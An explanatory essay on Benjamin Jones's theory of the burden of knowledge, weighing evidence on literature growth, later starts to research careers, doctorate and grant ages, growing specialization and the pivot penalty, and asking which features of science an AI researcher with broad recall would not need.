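# The burden of knowledge: how limits of human memory and lifespan shape science, and what an AI researcher would not need

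## Why growing knowledge strains a limited mind

The burden of knowledge is the growing amount a person must learn before they can add something new to a field. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, named the idea. He argues that science keeps accumulating results while the people who must learn them keep roughly the same memory, reading speed and working life. He thinks this is why researchers now start later, master a smaller part of science and work in larger teams. If he is right, some of the ways people organise research exist only because one person can learn a limited amount. A researcher with broad recall, meaning the ability to draw on published knowledge from many fields at expert level, would not need them, and AI models may become such researchers.

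Albert Einstein raised this concern in 1932, before economists studied it. In a tribute for the seventieth birthday of Arnold Berliner, editor of the German science journal *Die Naturwissenschaften*, collected in *The World As I See It*, he observed that knowledge had deepened in every science while "the assimilative power of the human intellect is and remains strictly limited". Each investigator therefore had to work on a smaller and smaller section of the whole. Einstein thought the loss of overview was worse still. He compared the situation to the Tower of Babel and feared that specialization would reduce the scientist to a kind of mechanic. Jones (2026) read part of this passage in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, and said that Einstein had perhaps put the burden of knowledge best.

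### From more knowledge to narrower people

Jones developed the theory in a 2009 paper, "The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'". The account below relies on Jones (2010), *As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?*, which restates the argument and its main findings for readers interested in policy.

Everyone has to study to reach the knowledge frontier, the edge of what is known in a field, where new work begins. If knowledge accumulates, each generation may have more to learn before getting there. Newton said that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones adds that one must first climb up their backs, and that the climb can get harder as the giants grow.

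A person who has more to learn can study for more years and start original work later, or can specialize in a smaller share of all knowledge. But a narrow expert often cannot carry out a broad idea alone, so experts work with others who know different things. In his 2026 talk, Jones contrasted the two Wright brothers with the thirty or so PhD disciplines that go into a modern airliner's jet engines.

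Each of these responses has a drawback. Longer study uses up working years. Narrow expertise leaves a person with fewer ideas to combine, and Jones, like many who write about creativity, thinks new ideas are mostly new combinations of existing things. Teams have to divide the work and the credit.

In his tribute, Einstein praised Berliner's work on another response to the burden, making knowledge easier to learn, which has less of a place in Jones's scheme. Berliner persuaded successful scientists to explain their fields to scientists in other fields, and he wrote a physics textbook. A medical student told Einstein that without the book he could never have grasped the principles of modern physics in the time he had. Good summaries put more knowledge into each page, which makes it hard to measure the burden by counting publications.

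### The arithmetic of a shrinking share

Jones's own arithmetic is short. Let N be the number of papers in the world and Q the number that one person has time to learn. The share of knowledge that the person knows is then

s = Q/N.

If Q stays fixed while N grows, s falls at the rate N grows. Jones counted the journal articles in Web of Science, a large index of research publications, and found that the number published each year grew by an average of 5.5% a year, doubling every 13 years. The index held 941,000 articles from 2006 alone, which cited 4.4 million different earlier articles. The 5.5% is the growth rate of new papers per year rather than of the total stock, but if that rate holds steady for long enough, the stock ends up growing at the same rate.

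Over a 40-year working life, growth of 5.5% a year multiplies N by 1.055⁴⁰, or about 8.5. A researcher who learns as much as a predecessor did 40 years earlier therefore knows a share of N only about 12% as large, and would have to learn 8.5 times as much to match the predecessor's share. This result is sensitive to the growth rate, and Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, cites estimates from about 5% a year to between 8% and 9%. The successor's share would be 14% of the predecessor's at 5% growth and less than 5% of it at 8% growth.

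Surveys can partly check whether Q really is fixed. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Scientists Reading Less?* (2014), scientists and social scientists in the United States estimated in 2012 that they read 22 scholarly articles a month, or 264 a year. The figure for 2005 was 27 a month. Scientific American reported this as a fall, but the difference was not statistically significant, and *Nature* corrected its version of the story. Carol Tenopir, the information scientist who led the survey, thought that people had probably run out of time to read more. The reported numbers had climbed from the survey's start in 1977 until 2005, so "roughly fixed" describes the recent plateau better than the whole period. These figures are also people's own estimates of how much they read, and they learn a good deal less than that.

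N is the weaker half of the fraction, because many papers repeat, confirm or slightly refine what other papers already contain, and a newcomer can skip them. Milojević tried to measure the growth of ideas separately from the growth of papers. She cut the titles of 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine, some from the 1880s, into short phrases that stand for concepts. She then counted the different phrases in each batch of 10,000 phrases, or about 3,000 articles. The number of papers per year had risen a hundredfold to a thousandfold, while the number of different concepts per batch had risen only a few times over. During the Second World War, the output of American physics journals fell by a factor of five with no loss in the range of topics, and in the 1970s, when output stood still, the range grew faster than at any other time. She also points out that textbooks and graduate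 courses have not grown exponentially.

Her measure probably understates the growth. A batch of 10,000 phrases cannot hold more than 10,000 different ones, so the count could not have shown a thousandfold rise in ideas even if there had been one. Each batch also covers only what scientists were writing about in that period, and leaves out older results that a student may still have to learn. The true growth in what a newcomer must master is presumably somewhere between her few-fold rise and the rise in papers, but nobody has a good estimate of it.

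A literature can also widen without deepening. New subjects can open up side by side, each taking little time to learn. Each person then knows a smaller share of science, but nobody has to start research later. Training takes longer only when the literature deepens, meaning that new results rest on longer chains of earlier ones. A falling s is therefore decent evidence that people know a narrower part of science, but much weaker evidence that they must start later. Depth can even shrink for a while. Jones notes that a scientific revolution, by replacing a field's foundations, may reduce what its students have to learn.

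### What one career can hold

By a rough estimate, a researcher can read about 36,000 articles in a career, less than 4% of the number Jones counted for 2006 alone. The estimate assumes articles of 8,000 words and two hours of reading every working day, 250 days a year, for 40 years. For reading speed, it uses the average in *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), which pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and put silent reading of English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, the career total of 20,000 hours covers about 286 million words.

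Even this estimate is generous, because Brysbaert's reading speed is for ordinary non-fiction, and a page of equations takes longer to read. American researchers reported reading 264 articles a year, which would come to about 10,600 over 40 years.

Reading faster would help only a little. Education Progress' *Does reading speed matter?* reports that comprehension and retention suffer at extreme speeds. The fastest speed that experiments have confirmed with comprehension is about 800 words a minute, in a laboratory set-up that flashed words one at a time in the same spot. Even if someone could keep that up for a whole career and lose nothing, they would read 3.4 times as fast as the average reader, and a literature growing at 5.5% a year grows by that factor in about 23 years. Doubling the hours of reading, or the length of a working life, would offset 13 years of growth. Any single improvement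 in Q offsets only a fixed number of years, because N keeps growing exponentially.

People also forget much of what they read once and never use again, and reviewing old material takes time they could spend on new material. Suppose a researcher reads 264 articles a year and each year forgets a tenth of those still in memory, a rate invented for illustration. The number remembered would level off at about 2,640, where yearly losses equal yearly gains. After 40 years the researcher would be close to that ceiling and would remember about a quarter of everything read. Another 160 years of work would add almost nothing to the total remembered. Real forgetting is less regular, since people keep what they use, but the example shows that memory and lifespan are separate limits, and that longer lives would do little for breadth of knowledge if memory stayed as it is.

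### Harder ideas are a separate problem

Research could also get harder even if researchers had no more to learn. Idea depletion is the claim that people make the easier discoveries first, so the remaining ones are harder for any researcher. Karnofsky's *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"* compares innovators to miners. He guesses that a copy of Shakespeare living today would at best have a career like that of the screenwriter Aaron Sorkin, because the copy would have the same talent but fewer easy ideas left to find.

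The essay *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas* lists the burden of knowledge and the depletion of easy discoveries as two possible reasons why research might yield less. They are easy to confuse because both predict less output per researcher. If the burden of knowledge were the only problem, a newcomer who knew the whole literature on the first day would be as well placed as any scientist of the past. But if the easy discoveries have gone, that newcomer would reach the frontier immediately and still find progress there as hard as everyone else does.

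*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence for depletion (this Jones is Charles I. Jones, another economist). It defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by a researcher's wage. In the clearest case, computer chips, keeping up the familiar doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper finds the same pattern in crop yields, medicine and the economy as a whole.

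Either depletion or the burden of knowledge would lower this ratio, so it cannot show which is responsible. Late starts, at least, seem to explain only a small part of the decline. Jones's 2010 review puts the delay in becoming an active innovator at six to eight years over the whole twentieth century. Losing eight years out of forty shortens a career by a fifth, which is far less than a factor of 18. Narrower expertise might have a larger effect, but these figures don't show how large.

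Part of the dispute over Bloom and colleagues' work is about what should count as "harder". Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort stayed about level and yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year. As total yields grew, that annual gain fell from 1.5% to 1%. Research therefore became less productive if measured by percentage growth, but not if measured by bushels added. Clancy finds wide agreement that steady percentage growth has needed more and more research, but he leaves open whether the cause is nature or the institutions of research.

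A more direct challenge comes from *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which followed the patents of US firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research input had risen. But a given rate of patent growth now came with slower growth of the firm. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* reports from an earlier version of the study that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by 50% since 1977, though the estimate was too noisy to be sure of any rise. It also reports that breakthrough patents, defined as those whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, had tripled per research dollar. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) finds that in US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, research became better at raising productivity, and new technologies made rivals'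 older ones obsolete sooner.

Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, and firms' patents show little about basic science. Still, if a dollar of research buys as many good inventions as it did in the 1970s, as these results suggest, neither depletion nor the burden of knowledge can have cut inventive output by much. Jones's mechanism could still be operating, because specialists in teams may be making up for what each of them does not know. But the case for the burden then has to rest mainly on how researchers train and organise themselves, since a fall in output is disputed and could have several causes even if it were real.

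### How to recognise a workaround

A workaround is a feature of science that exists because of a human limit and would lose its purpose if that limit were removed and nothing else changed.

A scientist who had read and remembered every original paper would gain little from a digest like Berliner's journal, so the digest is largely a workaround for limited reading and memory. Repeating a measurement would remain as useful as before, because perfect memory does nothing about a faulty instrument or a contaminated sample. A doctorate falls in between. Such a scientist would not need the years spent learning the literature, but would still need those spent practising at the bench or doing research.

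The thought experiment holds the rest of the world fixed, so a researcher with unlimited memory does not also get faster experiments, a bigger budget or easier problems. It also considers the limits one at a time, because a single feature of science often exists because of several limits. For example, people may form a team to pool what they know, to divide up more work than one person has time for, or to run a machine that needs many operators. Unlimited memory removes only the first of these reasons.

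Limited working hours and limited memory are separate constraints, though people easily confuse them. When Jones described AI as a research teammate, he mentioned that it can stay up all night and does not want credit. Neither advantage depends on how much it knows. A person who never slept could read and learn more, but even three times the reading hours would offset only about 20 years of growth in the literature, and a sleepless scientist with an ordinary memory would still have to specialize.

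Physical processes also limit how fast research can go. Jones contrasts algorithm design, which is done entirely on a computer, with cancer research, much of which has to be done in a wet lab, a laboratory that handles chemicals and living material. Cells in a dish divide at the same rate however much the researcher has read.

AI models make part of this thought experiment nearly real. Jones describes them as having read all the text available, which gives them far more material to combine than any person has, although they don't reliably recall everything they have read. A feature that fails the test may still last for a long time. For example, Jones noted in 2010 that the Nobel Prize and the Fields Medal, the best-known award in mathematics, still honoured individuals long after teams had become the usual source of the most cited work.

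## Why scientists and inventors start later

If new researchers have more to learn than their predecessors, they should be older when they make their first contributions. Jones checked this in three groups: Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics, great inventors, and ordinary holders of US patents. For the laureates, he used their age when they did the prize-winning research. He took the great inventors from two almanacs of technology; *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2008) gives Frank Whittle (the jet engine) and Steve Wozniak (an early personal computer) as examples. For the patent holders, he used age at first patent, which marks the start of a career rather than its high point. The average age rose in all three groups.

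| Group and age measured | People | Period | Rise in age, years per century | Rise with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobel laureates, at prize-winning work | 544 | 1873–1998 | 5.83 | 7.79 |
| Great inventors, at breakthrough | 286 | 1900–1991 | 4.86 | 8.18 |
| US patent holders, at first patent | 6,541 | 1985–1999 | 6.57 | 6.71 |

The controls account for differences between fields, as well as country of birth for laureates and great inventors, and the type of organisation that owned the patent for patent holders. The trends are steeper with these controls, which Jones reads as a sign that people have been moving into fields where they can still succeed young.

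The agreement between the groups is less certain than it looks in the table. The trend for great inventors has a standard error of 2.31, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 9.4 years per century. Individuals' ages also vary far more than the averages do. The year of the work accounts for only about 3% of the variation in laureates' ages.

The patent trend comes from just 15 years of data. A rate of 6.57 years per century means that the average age at first patent rose by about 0.9 years between 1985 and 1999, which is all that Jones observed. Quoting the rate per century makes it comparable with the other trends, but assumes that the average rose at the same pace for decades before 1985 and would continue to do so after 1999. A change in patent law or a boom in one industry could raise the average by a year without starting a lasting trend. A large sample makes the estimated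 slope for those 15 years more precise, but gives no information about other years.

### An ageing workforce or a later start

The average age at discovery can rise because there are more older researchers, even if people of each age are as productive as before. Suppose all researchers are either 30 or 50, and a 30-year-old is one and a half times as likely as a 50-year-old to make a great discovery. With equal numbers of each, the average age at discovery is 38. If the number of 50-year-olds doubles, the average rises to about 41.

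Jones separated the two effects with a formula. Let p(a) be the share of the population aged a, and x(a) the average capacity of people that age to make great discoveries. The probability that a given discovery came from someone aged a is then

P(a) = p(a)x(a) / Σ p(a)x(a),

where the sum runs over all ages. US census records gave him p(a), so he could use the discoverers' ages to estimate how x(a) had changed. He assumed that x(a) rises along an S-shaped curve as people finish their training and falls along another later in life. Then he let both curves shift over the century and fitted the model to 294 American-born laureates and inventors.

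The midpoint of the rising curve, roughly the age at which these people became active researchers, moved from about 23 in 1900 to about 31 in 2000, a shift of eight years, give or take about five. The falling curve hardly moved. Better health in middle age would have added discoveries at older ages, as would prize committees that increasingly rewarded lifetime achievement, but Jones found no such increase.

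If the population had kept its 1950 age structure, the later start alone would have raised the average age at great achievement by about five years, and the ageing population alone would have raised it by about three. In his 2010 review, Jones attributes about half the trend to each. Treating the raw trend as the effect of longer training therefore overstates that effect by about a factor of two.

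Jones (2005), in an earlier version of *Age and Great Invention*, also compared innovators with athletes, whose sports have fixed rules and no growing literature. The ages of baseball's most valuable players and track and field record-breakers did not rise. This is a weak check, as he concedes, because none of those athletes was over 40, while 41% of the great discoveries and inventions came after that age. An increase in the number of 55-year-olds would change the average age of laureates but not that of record-breaking sprinters.

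### Longer training and two natural experiments

Nobel laureates have also been finishing their education later. Among 505 of them, the age at highest degree, nearly always a doctorate, rose by 4.11 years per century between 1858 and 1990. Three in four of those who did their prize-winning work before 1900 had a PhD by 25, compared with one in five of those who did it after 1980. Later doctorates make up about half of the eight-year delay. Jones suggests that postdoctoral posts, temporary research jobs many scientists take after a PhD, may account for some of the rest.

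Because two quantities can both rise for a century without one causing the other, Jones looked for natural experiments, outside events that change one factor for some groups and not others. He used the World Wars, which interrupted people's studies. He compared laureates who had a first degree but no doctorate when war broke out in 1914 or 1939 with laureates who reached that stage in other years. Each war added about two years to the age at doctorate. The Second World War also added two to three years to the age at great achievement. The First World War had little effect on that age, but only 10 laureates were between degrees in 1914, compared with 66 in 1939.

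So people who missed part of their training had to make it up later. They may have needed the knowledge to do good research, or they may have needed a doctorate before a university would give them a laboratory. Lost years would have delayed them in either case, so the wars don't show which explanation is right. They also can't show that accumulating knowledge made training longer, since they didn't change how much there was to learn.

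Quantum mechanics comes closer to a test of that claim. Between 1900 and 1927, physicists replaced the classical theory of atoms and light. If old knowledge holds researchers back, a revolution that makes much of it unnecessary should let them start sooner. *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (Jones and Weinberg, 2011) looked for this effect among 525 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine. Among physicists whose prize-winning work dated from before 1905, 60% had done it by age 40. That share peaked at 78% in 1934 and fell to 19% by 2000. The share of physicists with a doctorate by 25 also rose and then fell. Chemistry and medicine had no comparable shift toward younger researchers.

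Jones and Weinberg also measured how old the references in each year's 100 most-cited physics papers were, compared with those in other sciences. By this measure, physics relied most on recent work in about 1935. Established physicists began citing newer papers too, so the change did not come only from newcomers. Weinberg told the Kellogg School of Management (2011) that older scientists' more complete knowledge of earlier work "wasn't necessary to make important contributions to the field". Werner Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral examination at 21 because he knew so little classical electromagnetism, and two years later he developed the first full version of quantum mechanics.

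Physics was also becoming more theoretical at the time, and theorists did their prize-winning work about 4.4 years earlier in life than experimenters. The same dip in age appears among theorists alone and among experimenters alone, so the move towards theory can't be the whole explanation. But this is one revolution in one field, and Jones and Weinberg say they have not identified causes. Jones is less cautious in the 2010 review, where he treats the episode as a natural experiment.

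One of their results fits the training explanation poorly. Laureates who finished their highest degree a year later did their prize-winning work only about 0.3 years later. At that rate, a four-year rise in the age at doctorate would delay great work by little more than a year. Differences between individuals may be a poor guide to what happens when a whole field's training lengthens, since some people take their degrees late for reasons unrelated to research. Still, later doctorates seem to explain less of the delay in great work than the matching trends suggest.

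### What the delay costs

A late start makes science less attractive to people choosing a career. Let V be the value of a scientific career, counting pay, status and enjoyment, at the moment when training ends. People value future rewards less than present ones. Jones assumes a discount rate of 10% a year, partly because an extra year of schooling raises wages by about that much. With continuous discounting, a delay of t years leaves a career worth

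V × e^(−0.1t).

A six-year delay reduces V by 45%, and an eight-year delay reduces it by 55%. These losses depend heavily on the rate. At 5%, they would be 26% and 33%.

Longer lives make up for very little of the income lost to a later start, because at a 10% discount rate, a year's pay received 50 years from now is worth less than 1% of the same pay today. Growing markets help commercial inventors more, because they make patents more valuable. In a rough calculation, Jones sets world population growth of 1.5% a year against annual losses of 1.1% from sharing credit in larger teams and 0.8% from longer training, so the value of an inventor's career falls by only 0.4% a year. Basic researchers usually have no patent to sell. Jones estimates that to keep their careers equally attractive, their pay would have to grow 0.8% a year faster than pay in careers where training has not lengthened.

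The calculation assigns no value to the extra years of training themselves. Doctoral students receive stipends, many enjoy learning, and some publish important work, so the real loss is probably smaller.

Society also loses the research that people would have done in those years. Jones estimates that the later start cut innovators' lifetime potential by 30% over the twentieth century. He compares this with the roughly two-thirds fall in the average American research worker's contribution to productivity growth, and concludes that late starts explain nearly half of it. That seems too high, because such losses multiply. A 30% loss leaves 70% of the original output, so something else must have cut the remainder by more than half to bring it down to a third. Late starts therefore account for closer to a third of the decline.

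How much the lost years matter also depends on why people do their best work when they do. The Scientist's *Younger Scientists Are More Innovative, Study Finds* reports that biomedical researchers are most innovative early in their careers. If this is because they are young, a late start wastes their best years, but if it is because they are new to the field, a late start only delays those years.

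### Training has stopped getting longer

Since the mid-1990s, American doctorates in science and engineering have become shorter. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*, the median time from starting graduate school to earning the doctorate was 6.4 years in 1974, 7.7 in 1994 and 6.8 in 2024. In the biological sciences it was 6.2 years in 1974 and 6.4 in 2024. The 1994 peak falls within the period Jones used for his patent trend, which is another reason not to extrapolate that trend over a century.

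People are also finishing doctorates younger. The median age of new science and engineering doctorate recipients was 30.7 in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Median age and age distribution of research doctorate recipients*. Hoffer and Welch, of the survey organisation NORC, gave a median of 31.8 for 2003. The 2003 figure excludes health sciences, where graduates are older, so the fall would probably be slightly larger if both figures covered the same fields.

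The age at which researchers win their first major grant has levelled off. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, gives a grant called the R01 that often launches an independent laboratory. *The Effects of Aging on Researchers' Publication and Citation Patterns* reports that researchers with PhDs won their first NIH grant at an average age of 34.3 in 1970 and 41.7 in 2004. It also cites forecasts that new grantees could be 48 or even 54 by 2016, which proved far too high. The average for first-time grantees with any degree was 42.6 in 2007, according to NIH's *NEDB Special Topic Average Age* (2008), and 43.1 in 2025, according to NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026).

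The literature kept growing throughout this period. Jones's theory is consistent with the plateau if people have specialized more instead of studying for longer, but the theory then depends more heavily on evidence that they have.

The plateau may also reflect decisions that universities made for other reasons. Bowman, Eden and Myers (2026), in *The 4-Year Ph.D. Is a Design Choice*, argue that programmes whose students finish on time plan for it from admission onwards, and note that universities struggle to sustain even five years of funding. If budgets and programme rules help set the length of a doctorate, that length is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. The shortening since 1994 doesn't show that the burden has eased, and the lengthening before it may have been partly due to how universities ran their programmes.

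### Grants, queues and credentials

Elias Zerhouni, a former director of NIH, called the ageing of grant recipients the most important issue for American science. A common explanation was that older reviewers favoured older applicants. In *Changes in the National Cancer Institute's R01 workforce*, Antman, Gorelik and colleagues tested this at NIH's largest institute. They compared success rates across nine age groups in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2016 and found no significant differences in any year. Older people won more grants because many more of them applied. Between 1990 and 2016, the number of applicants aged 65 to 69 grew eightfold, while the number aged 35 to 39 stayed flat.

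Figures for NIH as a whole are similar. In 2023, NIH funded 29.8% of applicants who were within ten years of their final degree or clinical training and had not yet won a major grant, and 31.9% of established researchers (NIH, 2026). When funding tightened in 2025, the rates for early-career and established researchers both fell by seven percentage points, to 19% and 20%, according to AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*. NIH has given early-career applicants special consideration since 2009, which could hide some bias in the recent figures, but the cancer institute's rates were already equal in 1990 and 2000. Bias could still discourage young people from applying, which success rates wouldn't show.

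In biomedicine, most of the delay seems to come from a queue for permanent posts rather than a growing burden of knowledge. Antman and colleagues found that the median time from PhD to first R01 grant doubled from 6 years in 1990 to 12 in 2016, while the age at PhD rose only slightly. About two-thirds of the extra wait came before researchers submitted their first application. The end of mandatory retirement for professors in 1994 and the large baby-boom generation also kept more senior people in their jobs. Some of the added years may have gone into learning, since postdocs do learn on the job. But a field's knowledge would have had to deepen very quickly to require six more years of study after the doctorate within a single generation, and the wait stopped growing in the mid-2000s.

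Laureates in other fields were already taking their doctorates later in the first half of the century, which a queue in American biomedicine can't explain but rising demand for credentials might. If a doctorate mainly signals ability, people may need longer degrees to stand out even when they have no more to learn. Jones considers a version of this explanation in which researchers need a reputation to win large grants. He replies that laureates in economics got older too, though they had little need for such grants. That reply is weak, because his data include only 53 economists and people need credentials to get jobs as well as grants.

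Benjamin Jones has a better argument, which considers breadth of expertise as well as training time. Suppose that E = bD, where E is years of training, b is the breadth of a person's expertise and D is the distance to the knowledge frontier. If people train for longer and still end up narrower, D must have grown. Credential inflation would explain the longer training but not the narrower expertise. The argument requires E to measure time spent learning, not time spent waiting, so it works better for the long rise in the age at doctorate than for the recent delay at NIH.

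Longer lives might also encourage longer training, because people have more time to use what they learn. Jones doubts that this mattered much. In 1900, American boys who reached age ten could already expect to live past 60, and most great work comes well before that. Gradually rising life expectancy also can't explain why physicists alone got younger in the 1920s.

### When new theories replace old ones

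Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about the economics of progress, objects that new theories often replace old knowledge instead of adding to it, which reduces what people must learn. For centuries, astronomers placed the Earth at the centre of the universe and added loops called epicycles to the planets' paths to match what they saw. Learning that system well enough to improve it could take a lifetime. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre, and his successors could improve on his model without mastering the epicycles.

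The usual reply is that whoever replaces a theory must first master it to show that the new one is better, and that only later generations can skip it. Many old theories also survive as useful approximations, and schools still teach Newton's mechanics a century after Einstein. Heisenberg's near-failure suggests that full mastery isn't necessary, since he helped overturn classical physics with large gaps in his knowledge of it. But he and his contemporaries did need some of the old material. As Jones points out, Paul Dirac drew on Hamiltonian mechanics, a nineteenth-century reformulation of Newton's, and Einstein drew on Maxwell's electromagnetism.

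Jones argues that if such replacements were common, ages would keep dipping as they did in physics, but his data show only one clear dip over the twentieth century. Weinberg, however, told Scientific American that future revolutions might make discoverers younger again. Tabarrok has therefore identified a real exception to the burden of knowledge, and one that Jones's own theory predicts, but the laureates' ages suggest that it is rare.

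Tabarrok also objects that institutional decay would explain the same evidence. He argues that closed networks of applicants and reviewers keep rewarding the same ageing group, cautious funders prefer incremental work, and universities that sell exclusivity add hurdles as more people apply. This account fits the wait for a first NIH grant well, but it fits the wider evidence less well. Patent holders, many of whom work for companies, also started later, even after Jones allowed for the type of organisation that owned the patent. Laureates' age at doctorate began rising long before the modern grant system existed. To explain the dip in physics, institutions would have had to improve in that field alone for a few decades and then decay again. Growing knowledge seems the better explanation for the slow rise in starting age over the century, and institutions for much of the sharper rise in biomedicine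 after about 1980.

### What the years of training supply

Better recall could replace only some of what a researcher acquires during those years. The facts, methods and results in the literature are the part that accumulates, and the workaround test removes only the years spent learning them.

Practical skill takes time to acquire even when there is little new to learn. Jones cites psychology research suggesting that expertise takes at least ten years in fields as different as science, music, sport and chess. The rules of chess have hardly changed in centuries, so new rules can't explain why beginners practise for so long. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people pass on by practice and contact and never fully write down. However, Jones also complains of apprenticeships that burden future innovators with routine tasks of little training value, and suggests giving those tasks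 to a separate group of professionals.

Students also learn to judge which problems deserve their time and which results to trust, and they seem to learn some of this from their advisers. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, measured how readily scientists moved into new fields over their careers. Among 87,840 scientists whose advisers they could identify, students tended to resemble their advisers in this respect. Students may choose advisers who already think like them, so the resemblance doesn't prove that advisers pass this trait on. Training can also narrow a researcher's judgment. Lin and colleagues found that scientists tend to keep relying on work they met early in their careers, and that those who rely on it less are more likely to keep producing disruptive work.

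Contacts and certification depend on other people. An adviser introduces students to future collaborators and employers, and a doctorate gives strangers evidence that its holder can probably do competent research. Someone who had memorised every paper in a field would still need both, unless others could check the work so easily that they didn't care who had done it.

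## Why researchers specialize more narrowly

If the burden of knowledge kept rising after American doctorates stopped getting longer, researchers must have coped mainly by specializing.

### One field or three

A learner with 12,000 hours for study, about six years of full-time work, can reach the frontier of three fields if each takes 4,000 hours. As fields deepen, each frontier takes longer to reach, so the learner can reach fewer of them in the same time.

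| Hours to reach a field's frontier | Frontiers reached, studying one field at a time | Share of each field learned if hours are spread over three |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 3 | 100% |
| 6,000 | 2 | 67% |
| 12,000 | 1 | 33% |
| 24,000 | 0 | 17% |

At 24,000 hours, the learner has to study for twice as long or settle for half a field.

Whether a researcher should divide study time among several fields depends on how useful partial knowledge is. Someone who splits 12,000 hours equally among three fields that each take 12,000 hours to learn gets a third of the way into each. If that is too little to contribute to any of them, the researcher produces nothing. But if a little knowledge of a second field is enough to borrow a method from it, some breadth is useful even when fields are deep. Breadth also takes less time when fields overlap. If two fields each take 8,000 hours but share half their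 material, the second takes only 4,000 more, and the learner can reach both frontiers in 12,000 hours. The pressure to specialize should therefore be strongest where partial knowledge is useless and neighbouring fields have little in common.

### Solo inventors switch fields less often

Jones used patents to check whether inventors had become more specialized. He took consecutive patents by the same person and calculated the chance that the second was in a different field of technology from the first. For inventors working alone, that chance fell between 1975 and 1993, both overall and in 34 of 36 technology areas. Inventors working in teams kept switching as often as before.

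The scale on Jones's graph runs from 51% to 57%, so the chance that a lone inventor changed fields fell by only a few percentage points in 18 years and stayed above 50%.

The contrast between lone inventors and teams matters more than the size of the fall in field switching. A lone inventor has to supply all the knowledge an invention needs, while a team member can enter a new field with colleagues who already know it. If growing knowledge makes switching harder, it should affect lone inventors first. Teams also serve as a rough control group, because they would probably have switched less too if the patent office had redrawn its categories or if switching had become less rewarding for everyone. Jones also compared fields and found more specialization and more teamwork in those with deeper knowledge.

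However, inventors choose whether to work alone. Teamwork spread in all 36 technology areas, and if versatile inventors were the most eager to join teams, those still working alone would have been more specialized on average even if no individual had changed. Their arrival could also have hidden real narrowing among team members. Lone inventors might also have started filing several patents on one invention, which would make consecutive patents more alike. Ruling out these explanations would require following the same people as they moved between solo and team work.

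Scientists' publications show a similar trend. In *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, Risha, Lin and colleagues sorted papers into 292 research fields and called a scientist a specialist if at least half of their papers were in one field, and a generalist otherwise. The share of generalists fell from about 49% in the 1960s to 36% in the 2010s. Part of the drop may come from the definition. A scientist with only three papers counts as a generalist only if all three are in different fields, so an increase in short publishing careers would make scientists look more specialized.

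### The pivot penalty

If narrow expertise is valuable, people who leave their own area should do worse. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, including Jones, 2025) tests this and reports a "pivot penalty", meaning that a work's impact falls as its authors move further from their earlier research. The study covers 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents, according to Academica's *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields*. A longer draft, *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2024), gives the method and most of the detail.

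To measure distance, they counted how often a new paper cited each journal and compared this with the journals its author had cited in papers from the previous three years. Treating the two sets of counts as vectors, R_new and R_past, they defined the size of the pivot as

Φ = 1 − (R_new · R_past) / (|R_new| |R_past|).

An author who cites the same journals in the same proportions as before scores 0, and one who cites none of their earlier journals scores 1. If an author's earlier references were all to one journal and the new paper splits its references equally between that journal and another, the score is 0.29. For patents, the team used technology codes instead of journals.

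The team counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Papers with the smallest pivots were hits 7.4% of the time, and those with the largest pivots 2.2% of the time. For patents, the rates were 8.0% and 3.8%. Part of the gap may arise because abler researchers pivot less, so the team also compared each person's papers with that person's other papers. In that comparison, papers with the smallest pivots had a hit rate 2.1 percentage points above the author's average, and those with the largest pivots had one 1.8 points below it.

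In 93% of 154 scientific fields, the further researchers moved from their previous work, the less impact their new work tended to have. This drop in impact grew in 88% of the fields over the five decades from 1970. Jones's theory predicts this increase, because newcomers have more to learn as a field accumulates knowledge.

Large pivots were even scarcer among the top 0.1% of papers than among the top 5%, which gives no support to the idea that outsiders fail often but sometimes produce something extraordinary. The papers' references suggest a reason. Earlier studies found that high-impact papers mostly combine familiar material, with a few unusual combinations. Hill and colleagues found that papers with large pivots had many unusual combinations but few familiar ones. Researchers who made large pivots apparently had fresh ideas but lacked the background knowledge that insiders take for granted.

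People may also change direction because their old work has stopped going well, in which case the trouble caused the move. The team therefore looked at 13,456 retractions, in which journals withdrew papers as unreliable. A retraction gives other researchers who had built on the paper an outside reason to move. The comparison group had cited different papers from the same journal and year. After a retraction, the 146,744 affected researchers made pivots that were 0.025 larger on average, and their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points relative to the comparison group.

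That fall seems too large for the move alone to explain. The hit rate drops by 5.2 points from the smallest pivots to the largest, so an increase of 0.025 in pivot size should lower it by about 0.13 points. Unless forced moves are far more damaging than voluntary ones, losing a result they had relied on probably hurt these researchers in other ways.

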